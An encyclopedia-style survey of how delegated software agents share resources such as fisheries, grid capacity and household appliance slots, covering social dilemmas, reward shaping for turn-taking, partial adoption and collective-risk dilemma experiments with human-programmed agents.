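# Cooperation and competition among delegated AI agents managing shared resources

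## Shared resources, delegation and load balancing

A delegated agent is software that chooses actions on behalf of a person or an organisation. In electricity, such agents decide when to run a heat pump, when to charge a car, or what price to ask for a power station's output. Each serves its own user, but they share resources such as a local cable, a bank of chargers or the combined output of a country's power stations. How well one agent does therefore depends on what the others do. Economists, computer scientists and power engineers study when such agents share a resource well and when they overload it, run it down, or cooperate at somebody else's expense.

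### Stocks and capacities

A shared resource is something several parties use, where one party's use leaves less for the others. Some shared resources regrow, and the standard example is a fishery, where the fish left this year produce next year's. Biologists often describe this growth with a logistic curve, in which a stock of size S grows each period by rS(1 − S/K), where K is the most the habitat can hold and r is a growth rate. An empty lake produces no new fish and a full one has no room for them, so growth is fastest when the stock is at half of K. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the same curve for a simulated energy reserve that several agents share.

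If a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish and their intrinsic growth rate, r, is 0.4, a stock of 50 tonnes grows by 10 tonnes a year before fishing, and a stock of 20 tonnes by only 6.4. Catching 8 tonnes a year leaves the larger stock growing but shrinks the smaller one every year until no fish are left. People who share a stock therefore need to limit their catch early, because a depleted stock supports a smaller catch than a healthy one.

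A power line, by contrast, can carry only a certain amount of current at any moment, and capacity left unused at three in the morning is no help at six in the evening. The same is true of a charging station with ten plugs. This kind of capacity renews itself each moment, and demand that exceeds it causes an overload, so users need to spread their demand over time. Using less in total helps only if the reduction falls in the crowded hours. Batteries fall between the two kinds of resource, because they carry energy from one hour to another and can run empty.

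### Social dilemmas, equilibria and patience

Suppose two skippers fish the same lake, and each can either hold back or catch as much as possible. If both hold back, each earns 10 a season. If neither does, each earns 6. If only one holds back, that skipper earns 4 and the other earns 12. Each skipper earns more by not holding back, whatever the other does (12 rather than 10, or 6 rather than 4), so both catch as much as they can and earn 6 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting in its own interest, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

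The outcome in which both skippers take freely is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone, since doing so would reduce that skipper's payoff from 6 to 4. Such an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anyone.

The skippers' incentives change if they meet every season and know of no last one, because they then have to weigh later seasons against the present one. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, expresses this weight. At 0.9, a payoff next season counts for nine tenths of the same payoff now. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, also interpret it as the probability of another round. Suppose each skipper holds back until the other cheats, then takes freely forever. Cheating gains 2 once (12 instead of 10) and loses 4 in every later season (6 instead of 10). With a discount factor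 d, those later losses are worth 4d/(1 − d) today, which exceeds 2 whenever d is above one third, so the skippers can sustain restraint only if they are patient enough. Results of this type are known as folk theorems. They show that restraint is a possible equilibrium, but taking freely every season remains one too.

A congestion game is a game in which the payoff of each option depends on how many parties pick it. For example, a hundred commuters choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 20 minutes. The short road takes 10 minutes plus a tenth of a minute for every car on it. If 50 commuters use the short road, they arrive in 15 minutes, so commuters on the wide road keep switching until all hundred are on the short road and it also takes 20 minutes. If the commuters alternated instead, with half of them on the short road each day, they would average 17.5 minutes. Taking turns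 like this is often the cooperative solution when the resource is a capacity. Perera and colleagues model the scheduling of household appliances as this kind of game.

A commuter who took the short road every day while the rest alternated would be free-riding, benefiting from the others' restraint without showing any. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory of collective action around free-riding in 1965. Free-riding is a constant threat to any arrangement that relies on goodwill, because each party can see that the arrangement would survive one defection.

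### Depletion and how users prevent it

The best-known account of how people overuse a shared resource comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, while everyone who grazes there shares the damage to the grass. Every herder reasons the same way, so the herds grow until the grass runs out. Many readers concluded that only a government could prevent this, by imposing rules from outside. H. Scott Gordon had already made the economic argument in 1954, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount, by showing that boats in an unregulated fishery compete away the surplus it could have yielded.

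Hardin's herders have no rules and no way to keep anyone out, a situation economists call open access. It is easy to confuse with the pasture's physical features, limited grass and difficult fencing, but those features don't determine what rules the herders adopt. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying the rules that real users had adopted. She and her colleagues coded case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems from around the world. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well.

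The specific rules varied so much from place to place that Ostrom gave up looking for a best set. The long-lived systems instead shared more general features. It was clear who was entitled to use the resource. Users, or monitors answerable to them, kept watch on how much each person took and on the state of the resource. Penalties began small and rose for repeat offenders, an approach known as graduated sanctions. Most of the people bound by the rules had a say in changing them. None of the groups relied on the punish-for-ever strategy that sustains cooperation in the example of the two boats.

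Laboratory experiments by Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker help to separate these factors. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one whose return depended on how much the whole group put in. Self-interested players were predicted to put a total of 64 tokens into the shared investment, while the group would have earned most at 36. Players who could not talk to each other put in even more than 64. Talking face to face raised earnings considerably, even though promises were not binding, and groups that chose their own system of fines came within about 10 percent of the best possible return. In a field experiment, Colombian villagers who faced a limit imposed from outside and occasional inspections took more from a hypothetical forest than those who had no limit but could talk to each other.

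Hardin's prediction roughly holds when users are anonymous and cannot communicate, but it often fails when they can talk and make rules. Many automated devices are in the first situation. A car charger, for example, has no information about who else is using the cable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues credit Turner with arguing as early as 1993 that artificial agents sharing a limited resource can reproduce the problem of the commons.

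### Balancing a grid

An electricity grid is an unusually constrained shared resource because supply must match demand at every moment and in every place. FERC's *2024 Energy Primer* (2024), an introduction to energy markets from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, gives the reasons. Storage covers only a small part of demand, so power stations have to produce most electricity as it is used. Appliances also depend on voltage and frequency staying close to set values, and a deviation in voltage can damage them. System operators, which run the grid, forecast the next day's demand to within roughly one to three percent, schedule power stations to meet it, and correct the remaining error as it appears. They also hold extra capacity, which the US Department of Energy calls the reserve margin, for the expected peak.

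Operators generally call on power stations in order of running cost, starting with the cheapest. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, so they run nearly all the time. Gas turbines, with capacities of 10 to 50 megawatts, cost little to build but a lot to run, so they run mainly when demand is high, such as on hot summer afternoons, or when another plant or a line fails. In a FERC example that the US energy laboratory NREL uses, the price is $80 per megawatt-hour when demand is 25 gigawatts and $240 when demand is 35 gigawatts.

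Demand in that example rises by 40 percent and the price triples. If all the power traded at the going price, the bill for one hour would rise from $2 million to $8.4 million. The customers who add the last few gigawatts pay only part of that increase, because the higher price applies to everyone else's electricity too. They are like the driver who joins a crowded road. For the same reason, a modest cut in demand at the right hour can be worth a lot.

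Operators of US regional electricity markets recalculate prices every five minutes, according to *Markets and Pricing* (Ferris, 2026), a University of Wisconsin talk that treats profit-seeking market participants as players in a non-cooperative game. FERC notes that the vast majority of households instead pay a preset monthly rate, which gives them no reason to avoid using power in expensive hours. Local transformers also have their own capacity limits, so demand that power stations can easily meet may still overload them.

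Demand response is meant to help balance electricity supply and demand by getting customers to change when or how much electricity they use in response to a price or a request. Customers can use less, as when an office dims its lights. They can run their own generators, as hospitals and data centres sometimes do. Or they can shift their use to another time, such as by running the dishwasher at night. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The Value of Demand Flexibility* (2025), uses the wider term demand flexibility and expects AI tools to make it easier to deploy. Customers who sign up receive direct payments, rebates or bill credits, and the IEA lists lower peak capacity and postponed grid investment among the benefits.

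Demand response programmes differ in who decides when to cut electricity use. In some, the system operator or utility decides, for instance by switching off water heaters remotely. In others, customers see a price that varies over the day and decide whether to respond. Companies also recruit customers who are too small to take part alone and offer their combined reductions to the market. A company that remotely switches or schedules many customers' devices is called a load controller. According to FERC, about 30.8 gigawatts of demand response took part in US regional markets in 2020, nearly as much as the total demand in the price example.

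If everybody shifts their demand to the same cheap hour, that hour becomes the new peak, a problem that going without does not cause. Perera and colleagues raise this objection against pricing schemes in which the price does not depend on demand.

### Principals and their agents

Few people want to check electricity prices several times a day, so they hand the job to a software agent. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Delegation means handing a strategic decision to an agent, which includes choosing its goal, rules or instructions, depending on how the agent works.

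The simplest agents follow fixed rules. A charger may start at midnight, or whenever the price falls below ten cents. The principal chooses the rule or accepts the manufacturer's setting, and can predict what the device will do. The charger doesn't adjust for how many others start at the same time unless somebody wrote that into the rule.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its behaviour, called a policy, by trial and error. A designer specifies a numerical reward, such as a score that falls as the electricity bill rises and falls further for every hour of delay. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards actions that have scored well. The principal, or the designer on the principal's behalf, decides what counts as success and leaves the means to the learning process. The reward need not equal the principal's own costs. Perera and colleagues, for example, add a bonus for successful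 coordination. The designer usually also sets the discount factor, an explicit number that determines how patient the agent is. Other agents may be learning at the same time, so a policy that worked last month can stop working even if the weather and the tariff have not changed.

A language-model agent receives its goal as an instruction in ordinary words, and a model usually trained by another company makes each decision. The principal chooses the wording and often the model. Much of the agent's behavior then depends on what the wording leaves out. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for example, told each of their agents to maintain its own electricity service but did not explicitly tell them to preserve the reserve they shared. Such an instruction also contains no discount factor, so an observer has to infer from the agent's choices how heavily it weighs later rounds against the present one.

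Principals also decide whether to use an agent at all. For a long time only some will, a state known as partial adoption, which allows a new form of free-riding. A household without an agent can run all its appliances at six in the evening and still benefit because its neighbours' agents have moved those neighbours' demand to the night.

Cooperation among agents can help or harm people outside the group. Skippers who agree to limit their catch keep the lake stocked, which benefits both them and the people who buy fish in ten years. The same skippers could agree on a minimum price for their fish. Their incentives would be the same, since each would gain most by breaking the agreement but all do better if everyone keeps it, yet buyers would pay more. On a power grid, agents that take turns charging hold down the peak price, even for households that have no agent. Agents that bid on behalf of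 power stations might cooperate just as well to keep the price up, which is collusion, and those households would pay more.

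## Household agents that schedule appliances

Dishwashers and clothes dryers can usually wait a few hours. Perera and colleagues modelled households that let software choose when to run them, and asked whether agents that each manage one household's costs could learn to take turns at popular times.

In their model, a household gives each appliance an earliest, a preferred and a latest start time, and assigns a monetary value to the inconvenience of each hour's shift from the preferred time. The household's agent then picks the start time. The household's cost is its electricity bill plus the value of this inconvenience. As in the earlier price example, the price in each hour rises with total demand, so one household's choice can raise its neighbours' bills.

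### Two households and one popular hour

In the simplest case, two households have one appliance each and prefer to run it at the same hour. If both do so, each pays $500. A household that moves its appliance by one hour on its own would pay $505, so neither moves. Together they pay $1,000, while the best joint plan would cost $800.

For a more realistic test, Perera and colleagues took appliance times from Australian household records and power stations' offers from 396 days of Australian market data. On 130 test days, they compared six agents, each learning separately, against a central solver that knew every household's appliances and minimised the total cost. No set of separate decisions can cost less than the solver's plan. When the agents' decisions cost more, it is hard to tell whether the agents were pursuing their own interests competently or had learned badly.

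A smaller test, with two agents that each schedule two appliances, is more informative on this point. The game has two Nash equilibria, one of which is also the cheapest plan overall, so self-interest does not rule out the best outcome. But agents that learned only from their own costs tended to settle in the worse equilibrium.

### When taking turns pays

Perera and colleagues then reduced the problem to a game they could solve by hand. Two households each choose either the preferred hour or another hour, labelled "away". In each cell below, household A's cost comes first.

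| | B: preferred hour | B: away |
|---|---|---|
| **A: preferred hour** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 + p |
| **A: away** | 1 + p, 0 | 2 + p, 2 + p |

The model measures costs relative to a household that has the preferred hour to itself, whose cost is set at 0. Sharing an hour adds 1 to each household's cost, and moving away from the preferred hour adds 1 + p. The inconvenience p is the amount by which moving is worse than sharing the preferred hour.

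If p is above 0, each household does better by staying at the preferred hour, whatever the other does. Staying costs it 1 rather than 1 + p if the other stays, and 0 rather than 2 + p if the other moves. Both therefore stay, at a total cost of 2. If p is between 0 and 1, the game is a social dilemma, because the total would fall to 1 + p if one of them moved. If p is above 1, there is no dilemma, because moving costs more than the congestion it relieves.

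On any single day, the cheaper plan leaves one household with the whole cost and the other with none, which is hard to agree to. Alternating who moves spreads the cost. If the household whose turn it is moves, it pays 1 + p today and nothing tomorrow. If it stays and the arrangement collapses, it pays 1 on both days. Moving therefore costs an extra p today and saves 1 tomorrow, which is worth δ today, where δ is the discount factor. Turn-taking is an equilibrium when p < δ. With p = 0.5, a household that alternates pays 1.5 one day and 0 the next, so its average daily cost falls from 1 to 0.75.

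### Whether agents find the better equilibrium

Using the preferred hour every day is also an equilibrium, so the condition p < δ does not determine what agents will do. Perera and colleagues describe a strategy with three letters, which give a household's choice on the first day, after the other household used the preferred hour, and after the other household moved away from it. PPP always uses the preferred hour. PPA starts there and then copies what the other household did the day before. APA starts away from that hour and then copies in the same way.

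A PPA household and an APA household alternate. Two PPA households each stay because the other stayed, so they never alternate. Two APA households keep moving away together and pay 2 + p every day, the worst outcome in the game. Households therefore alternate only if their opening moves differ, although nothing distinguishes them beforehand.

Perera and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, to see which strategies spread. In this model, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff, so strategies that do better than average become more common. They ran 1,000 simulations with two populations playing against each other and p set at 0.5.

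At δ = 0.51 turn-taking is only just an equilibrium, but the populations ended up not cooperating because opening away risks a large loss for a small gain. Against PPA, a household that opens away has a discounted average cost of (1 + p)/(1 + δ), or 0.993, compared with 1 if it stays. Against PPP, opening away costs 1.245. Risking a loss of 0.245 to gain 0.007 is worthwhile only if at least 97 percent of the other population would alternate (and none of them also opens away). At δ = 0.95 the possible gain is 0.23 and the possible loss 0.025, so opening away is worthwhile once about 10 percent would alternate, and turn-taking develops from most starting points.

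### Rewarding an agent for giving something up

Perera and colleagues' remedy is reward shaping, which means adding terms to a learning agent's reward to steer its behavior. They add a bonus for what they call the cost of cooperation. The agent calculates this by taking the cost it actually incurred and subtracting the cost of the cheapest schedule it could have chosen, given everyone else's total demand. In the dollar example, a household that moves while the other stays has a cost of cooperation of $5. The agent receives the bonus only if the household's choice lowered prices for others.

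The agent receives the bonus when it has cooperated in this sense and both its own cost and the cost to the rest of the population are below their recent averages. The two conditions on averages are meant to stop an agent from continuing to make sacrifices that nobody returns. The bonus is Ω × (cost of cooperation ÷ the household's cost), where Ω is a large number that the designer picks.

The agent needs only its own household's data, total demand and the price to calculate all this. It needs no information about who its neighbours are, what appliances they own or how much they mind waiting. This helps protect privacy and suits a market shared by thousands of anonymous households. However, an agent cannot identify which neighbours cooperated, so it cannot single out those who never do.

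In the simulation with one appliance each, the two agents learned to alternate and their costs dropped. With two appliances each, they reached the better of the two equilibria more often than before. In the replicator model, with Ω at 100, the populations converged on turn-taking at both δ = 0.51 and δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.51, the bonus takes 49 off the apparent cost of alternating, while real daily costs range only from 0 to 2.5. Opening away then looks worthwhile once 0.5 percent of the other population would alternate, compared with 97 percent without the bonus.

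A bonus of this size can also push agents into turn-taking that leaves the first household to move away worse off. Perera and colleagues found that agents converged on cooperative strategies even at very low values of δ. At p = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, for example, turn-taking fails the condition p < δ. By the cost formula above, the household that moves away first pays 1.15, more than the 1 it would have paid if both had stayed put, even though its agent still scores well.

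### Partial adoption and the claim of no regret

Perera and colleagues also tested what happens when a household installs such an agent but its neighbours don't. They let one population learn with the bonus and the other from its own costs alone. Both ended up with lower costs than when neither had the bonus, so the researchers call adoption "regret-free". When δ was low, however, the non-adopters gained more than the adopters. The adopters' agents were more likely to open away, and a household that opens away bears a cost first and recovers it later only if the interaction lasts long enough.

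The bonus makes the most difference where adopters keep the least of the benefit. If p = 0.5, δ = 0.51 and the adopter always opens away, the cost formulas give 0.993 for the adopter and 0.507 for the non-adopter, so the adopter saves less than 1 percent and the non-adopter nearly half. At δ = 0.95 the split is much fairer, at 0.77 and 0.73, but ordinary agents mostly find turn-taking there without a bonus.

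An adopter has no cause for regret compared with a world in which nobody adopts, but it may have cause if its neighbour had already adopted. At δ = 0.51, if a household adopts after its neighbour, chance decides who opens away, and the household can expect to pay 0.75. If it stays out and the pair still alternates, it pays 0.507. Staying out is cheaper in expectation as long as adopters open away more than half the time. Perera and colleagues acknowledge this free-riding and argue that it does not prevent the technology from entering the market. Their argument seems right for the first adopter, but it is much less clear that it holds for the second.

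Another reason to treat "regret-free" with caution is that the owner's bill counts for little in the agent's reward. In the appliance simulations, whenever the conditions for the bonus held, Perera and colleagues gave the household's actual cost a weight of 1 percent and the bonus a weight of 99 percent. Optimising mainly for the bonus is meant to lower the bill indirectly. It did so in these tests, but a household that buys the agent to save money is relying on the designer's choice of Ω and on neighbours who respond as the model's neighbours do.

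The claim also rests on costs after learning has finished. In the one-appliance simulation, a single batch of training data covered 20,000 simulated days, or about 55 years, so a real agent would have to do most of its learning in a simulator. The theory and the tests of the bonus both involve two players. Perera and colleagues list larger populations, more varied opponents and agents that do not learn in step with one another as future work.

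A later economic model gives a gloomier view of adoption over time. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) let people choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also defect. Each person sees the other's choice of agent before they play a one-shot social dilemma. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but cooperate only if they think the other side is likely enough to do the same. Because nobody can see anyone else's preferences, conditional cooperators may all defect out of caution. The cooperate-only agent removes this doubt by making its user's cooperation certain and visible.

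Selfish people can also see the restriction, and they exploit it to earn more. Ao and Wu assume that the preferences of people who earn more become more common in the long run. As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer people want the restricted agent, until adoption falls to zero. The population can end up with fewer cooperative people than if the technology had never existed.

The result does not carry over directly to appliance scheduling. Ao and Wu's restricted agent has to cooperate even with someone who is exploiting it, whereas APA goes back to the preferred hour after one day of getting nothing in return. Their process also works through slow changes in what people care about, while a household can switch off an agent quickly. But in both models the adopter is in a weak position, because others can take a larger share of the gain the adopter creates. Ao and Wu find that adoption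 can survive if users may refuse to deal with people whose agents are unrestricted, though not in every equilibrium. Neighbours on one cable cannot refuse to share it.

### Turn-taking in larger groups

In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues found that groups of two and four people in a repeated route-choice game often learned to alternate without any bonus after many rounds. Alternating becomes harder with each extra participant. If ten households rotate through one preferred slot, a household that gives it up today may wait nine days for its turn. A benefit nine days away keeps 63 percent of its value at a daily discount factor of δ = 0.95, but only 0.2 percent at δ = 0.51.

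Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, tested rotation among two to ten agents competing for a single prize. An agent that claimed the prize alone got the full reward. If several claimed it, each got a small fixed share, and if all claimed it, nobody got anything. The best arrangement was a strict rotation. The agents used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation.

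The agents did well on the usual measures, with reward fairness often above 0.9 out of 1. But those measures add up rewards over time and ignore their order. On measures that track who got the prize and when, the agents did worse than agents acting at random, by 34 to 74 percent on one measure. In groups of ten, coordination was equivalent to a perfect rotation among only about two agents. Memory of earlier episodes helped at some group sizes, but not consistently. On the measure with the sharpest differences, agents with memory scored 76 percent below random play in groups of five and 10 percent below it in groups of ten.

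The experiment suggests that turn-taking between two learners is weak evidence for turn-taking among ten. It also means that a fall in average cost or an even split of the savings would not be enough to show that a larger group had learned to take turns. These agents had no bonus for cooperation, so the experiment does not refute Perera and colleagues' method.

Large groups may not need strict rotation, however, because a price that rises with demand already spreads households out to some extent if their habits and equipment differ. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) studies this effect in home batteries. When the batteries respond to prices that their own demand cannot change, the whole fleet charges or discharges at full power in the same direction for 169 hours. When prices respond to the fleet, that happens for only 7 hours, even though the owners don't cooperate. As more batteries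 charge during the cheap hours, prices in those hours rise, and differences between households then determine when each battery runs.

The same feedback limits how many households can profit from one schedule. In *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated electricity markets for testing learning agents, 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries trade every 15 minutes. A single household that charges around midday and sells in the evening earns about €1.13 a day. As more households follow the same schedule, they push the midday price up and the evening price down, and the gain becomes a loss once somewhere between 210 and 240 households follow it. The best outcome therefore has only some households trading this way. Some agents settled on the schedule when they learned separate policies, but none did when they all shared one learned policy. A manufacturer that installs identical software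 in every home could have the same problem.

Agents can spread out their use and still miss the best joint plan. In the stylised model in *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025), selfish battery owners store surplus energy for profit and use far less of it than they could. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026) simulates a ten-household market and compares strategic scheduling by households with a planner that minimises the community's total bill. The planner's solution may leave some households worse off than if they had traded alone, so they may not accept it. Alternation deals with this by compensating each household on a later day, and a central plan would need payments or some other rule to do the same.

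### Aligned rewards and shared signals

Giving all agents the same goal, instead of having each minimise its own household's cost, may not be enough to coordinate them. In *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts*, Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026) simulated a district of 25 homes with heat pumps, solar panels and batteries. The homes together had to hold their demand constant without letting rooms get too hot or too cold. Agents that learned independently all received one reward for the whole district, so they had no reason to free-ride, but they still failed to keep demand close to the target.

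A central controller with perfect forecasts did better on demand, with an average bias of 8.8 percent, but it relied heavily on some of the homes, and rooms were outside the comfort range 24.8 percent of the time. The best balance came from having a central controller run the batteries and a learning agent in each home run the heating, which cut the bias to 4.8 percent and the time outside the comfort range to 16.8 percent. This result matters for Perera and colleagues' proposal because shaping rewards addresses only the conflict of interest, and agents with identical interests can still interfere with each other when they all learn at once and each sees only its own home.

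Better information may help with that. In *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026) studied agents in a simulated local energy market that, like Perera and colleagues' agents, never communicate directly. They observe prices and indicators for the whole system, such as congestion and reputation scores, and their rewards include such indicators too. The best fully decentralised version reached 91.7 percent of the coordination score of a benchmark that was trained and run centrally. Its balance of supply and demand varied 31 percent less than that of versions with central training and local decisions, but it leaned towards importing power and traded less between neighbours than the central benchmark. So agents can coordinate quite well through public signals, but these signals go well beyond total demand and price, and somebody has to compute and publish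 them.

### Keeping track of favours

Another approach gives up anonymity. In *Incentivising Prosocial Behaviour in Community Energy Using Multi-agent Systems*, Brooks, Powers and Borg (2025) simulated households that share a renewable energy source. Every day each household wants four one-hour slots for its appliances and receives four at random, which keeps total demand flat. Agents then swap slots. A selfish agent accepts a swap only if it gains a slot it wants. A social agent also accepts a swap that doesn't benefit it, as long as it loses no slot it wants and the other agent has done it a favour before.

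After 100 days, populations made up entirely of social agents had 83 percent of their wishes met, close to the possible 85 percent, while entirely selfish populations stayed at about 68 percent. Brooks and colleagues then started populations with equal numbers of social and selfish agents and let agents copy others that were doing better. When preferences were spread evenly over the day, the social strategy took over in every run. With demand patterns from a UK household survey, where many people want the same hours, the outcome depended heavily on group size. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the social strategy took over.

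| Households | One typical demand pattern | Half single pensioners, half single non-pensioners |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 84 | 85 |
| 96 | 56 | 90 |
| 192 | 1 | 42 |

Agents in a small group meet the same partners often enough to build up favours, but those in a large group seldom do. In a large group, an agent can also earn favours while social, then turn selfish and keep collecting them. Mixed groups do better because their members want different hours and have more to trade. However, in very small groups of 24 households, even the successful social populations had only 62 percent of their wishes met, compared with 72 percent in groups of 96. The outcome also depends on how readily agents switch strategy. When Brooks and colleagues halved the strength of imitation in the mixed group of 96, the social strategy won all 100 runs.

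*Cooperative Flexibility Exchange* (Khalid and Pournaras, 2025) simulates 1,000 household agents that do not need favours, because they balance demand before any swapping begins. Each agent picks one of ten possible plans, weighing its own comfort against the balance of the whole system. Agents then swap slots, but only when one gains, the other loses nothing and total demand stays the same. The swaps improved comfort without harming the system. However, the more selfishly agents favoured their own comfort in planning, the worse the system's balance became. When the population was selfish, agents near the top of the network that passes information around also got better plans. All 1,000 households took part in the planning, so the simulation does not show what would happen if some neighbours stayed out, a case that Perera and colleagues do examine, though only for two players.

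### Residents who can say no

No people took part in Perera and colleagues' study, although its title refers to human-agent dilemmas. The study simulates non-adopters as cost-minimisers, and residents of adopting households never interfere with their agents. Experimenters have put people in charge of agents in other social dilemmas, but with appliances it also matters whether residents will let the agent carry out its plan.

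In *EnergyBridge*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure a home's flexibility as the demand it could physically shift, multiplied by the fraction its residents authorise and the fraction of that the home then delivers. A home that could shift 2 kilowatts contributes 0.8 kilowatts if its residents authorise half of that and its equipment delivers 80 percent of the authorised amount. In the paper's simulations, a language model plays the residents and accepts, rejects or asks for changes to each plan. Wu and colleagues checked the model against 584 judgments by people playing the same roles. It ranked the control methods in the same order as the people did, and its acceptance rates differed from theirs by 5.3 percentage points on average. However, the people were judging plans for invented characters, not for their own homes.

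Refusals would be particularly damaging to the kind of turn-taking Perera and colleagues describe, because PPA and APA both copy what the other household did the day before. If a resident overrides the agent once and runs the dryer at the preferred hour when it was the household's turn to move, both households use that hour that day. Each agent then copies the other, and both stay at that hour every day afterward. An agent for real homes would need some way to resume alternating after a lapse, but that would give a household that never moves another chance to free-ride.

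## People who program agents to contribute for them

The appliance studies used simulated households instead of people. Other researchers have paid volunteers to set up an agent to play for money on their behalf. Several of these experiments use a game in which a group has to raise a fixed sum together, so researchers can measure both how much delegators give and how often their groups succeed.

### The collective-risk dilemma

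Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 as a model of climate policy. Each member of a group starts with some money and pays part of it into a common account over ten rounds. If the account reaches a target by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a known probability, called the risk, that they all lose what they have left. Nobody gets contributions back in either case.

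Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used groups of six, a target of 120 units and a risk of 90 percent. Each person started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each round. A fair share of the target was 20 units per person, or 2 per round. They compare this to an apartment building where each tenant's agent has to meet that tenant's needs without draining a shared battery.

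If everyone pays a fair share, each member keeps 20 units. If one member then pays 2 less, the group misses the target and that member has a 10 percent chance of keeping 22, which is worth 2.2 on average. Nobody gains by cutting back alone, so everyone paying the fair share is a Nash equilibrium. Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium, because one member paying in all 40 units would still leave the account far below the target of 120. When nobody pays, each member keeps only 4 on average. The members also disagree about who should pay, since each would like the others to give more than 2 per round.

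### Choosing or configuring an agent

In one version of the experiment, people chose one of five agents before the game began and then watched it play. Three of the agents always paid the same amount (0, 2 or 4). A "compensator" paid only if the other members had together paid 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent paid only if they had together paid 10 or more. Participants saw the agents labelled with letters, so the names could not influence them. In another version, people configured their own agent. They set its first contribution, a threshold, and how much it would pay when the others' contributions were above, equal to or below that threshold.

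| Who made the contributions | Groups | Reached the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, deciding each round | 12 | 8 | 66.7% |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Agents that people configured | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 | 68.8% |

Groups succeeded more often when all their members delegated, but the samples are small. One more failure among the configured agents would have cut their success rate from 87.5 to 75 percent. Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in six, according to an exact test. The groups of people also came from an earlier experiment, and in Milinski's original study only 5 of 10 groups succeeded at the same risk. Delegating groups can therefore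 succeed quite reliably, but these results are weak evidence that delegation raises the success rate.

The agents people chose are more informative than the ones they configured, because 90 people chose an agent and only 48 configured one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared the choices with a model based on how people had behaved when playing directly. People chose the agent that contributed nothing less often than the model predicted, and chose the reciprocal agent and the agent that always contributed 4 more often. Only 8.3 percent of the configured agents never contributed. In an earlier version of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), most participants said they had wanted to maximise the group's chance of success rather than their own earnings. However, earnings varied more among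 delegators than among people who played directly, so some people contributed more to the group's success than others.

### Groups that mix people and agents

The mixed groups had three people and three agents. The researchers took the agents from configured groups that had reached the target, expecting these agents to draw the people into cooperating. Eleven of the 16 mixed groups succeeded, about the same rate as for people alone. But in the mixed groups that succeeded, people more often paid 4 after the second round than people in successful all-human groups did.

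Afterwards, the researchers asked the human players whether people or agents had contributed more. In failed groups, 80 percent of the 15 people said that people had, although the agents had contributed 0.33 percent more. In successful groups, 48 percent of 33 people said the same, although the agents had contributed 8.48 percent more. Most players could not tell which members were agents, so they cannot have based this belief on how the agents played. They seem to have assumed that software would be selfish, especially when they were looking for someone to blame. When only some members of a group delegate, the others may therefore give an agent's owner little credit for its generous contributions.

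### A lower risk and a surprise second game

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran a larger online experiment with 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80, so a fair share was still 20, but the risk was only 50 percent. If everyone pays a fair share, each member keeps 20 for certain. If everyone pays nothing, each has an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. A group that misses the target may therefore have tried and failed, or its members may have preferred to gamble.

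Players in some groups could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round, while those in other groups could contribute 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. In 71 groups everyone configured an agent, and in 44 everyone played directly. Delegators filled in a table that gave the agent's first contribution and its response to each possible average contribution by the others in the previous round. They could also set a level of the common account at which the agent would switch to a second list of responses. After the game, the researchers held an unannounced second game with the same groups, and delegators could reprogram their agents for it.

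With three possible contributions, delegating groups paid in more than the other groups in both games. Their accounts averaged 91.78 in the first game and 79.85 in the second, but they did not reach the target significantly more often. With five possible contributions, delegating groups paid in about as much as the others, but only about half of them reached the target, compared with 91 percent of groups that played directly. Across both versions of the first game, 42 of 71 delegating groups reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 other groups.

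The number of options mainly affected people who played directly. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that with five options a selfish member can pay 1 rather than 0, which provokes the others less. With three options, the only way to pay less than a fair share in a round is to pay nothing, and the others may retaliate by giving up on the target.

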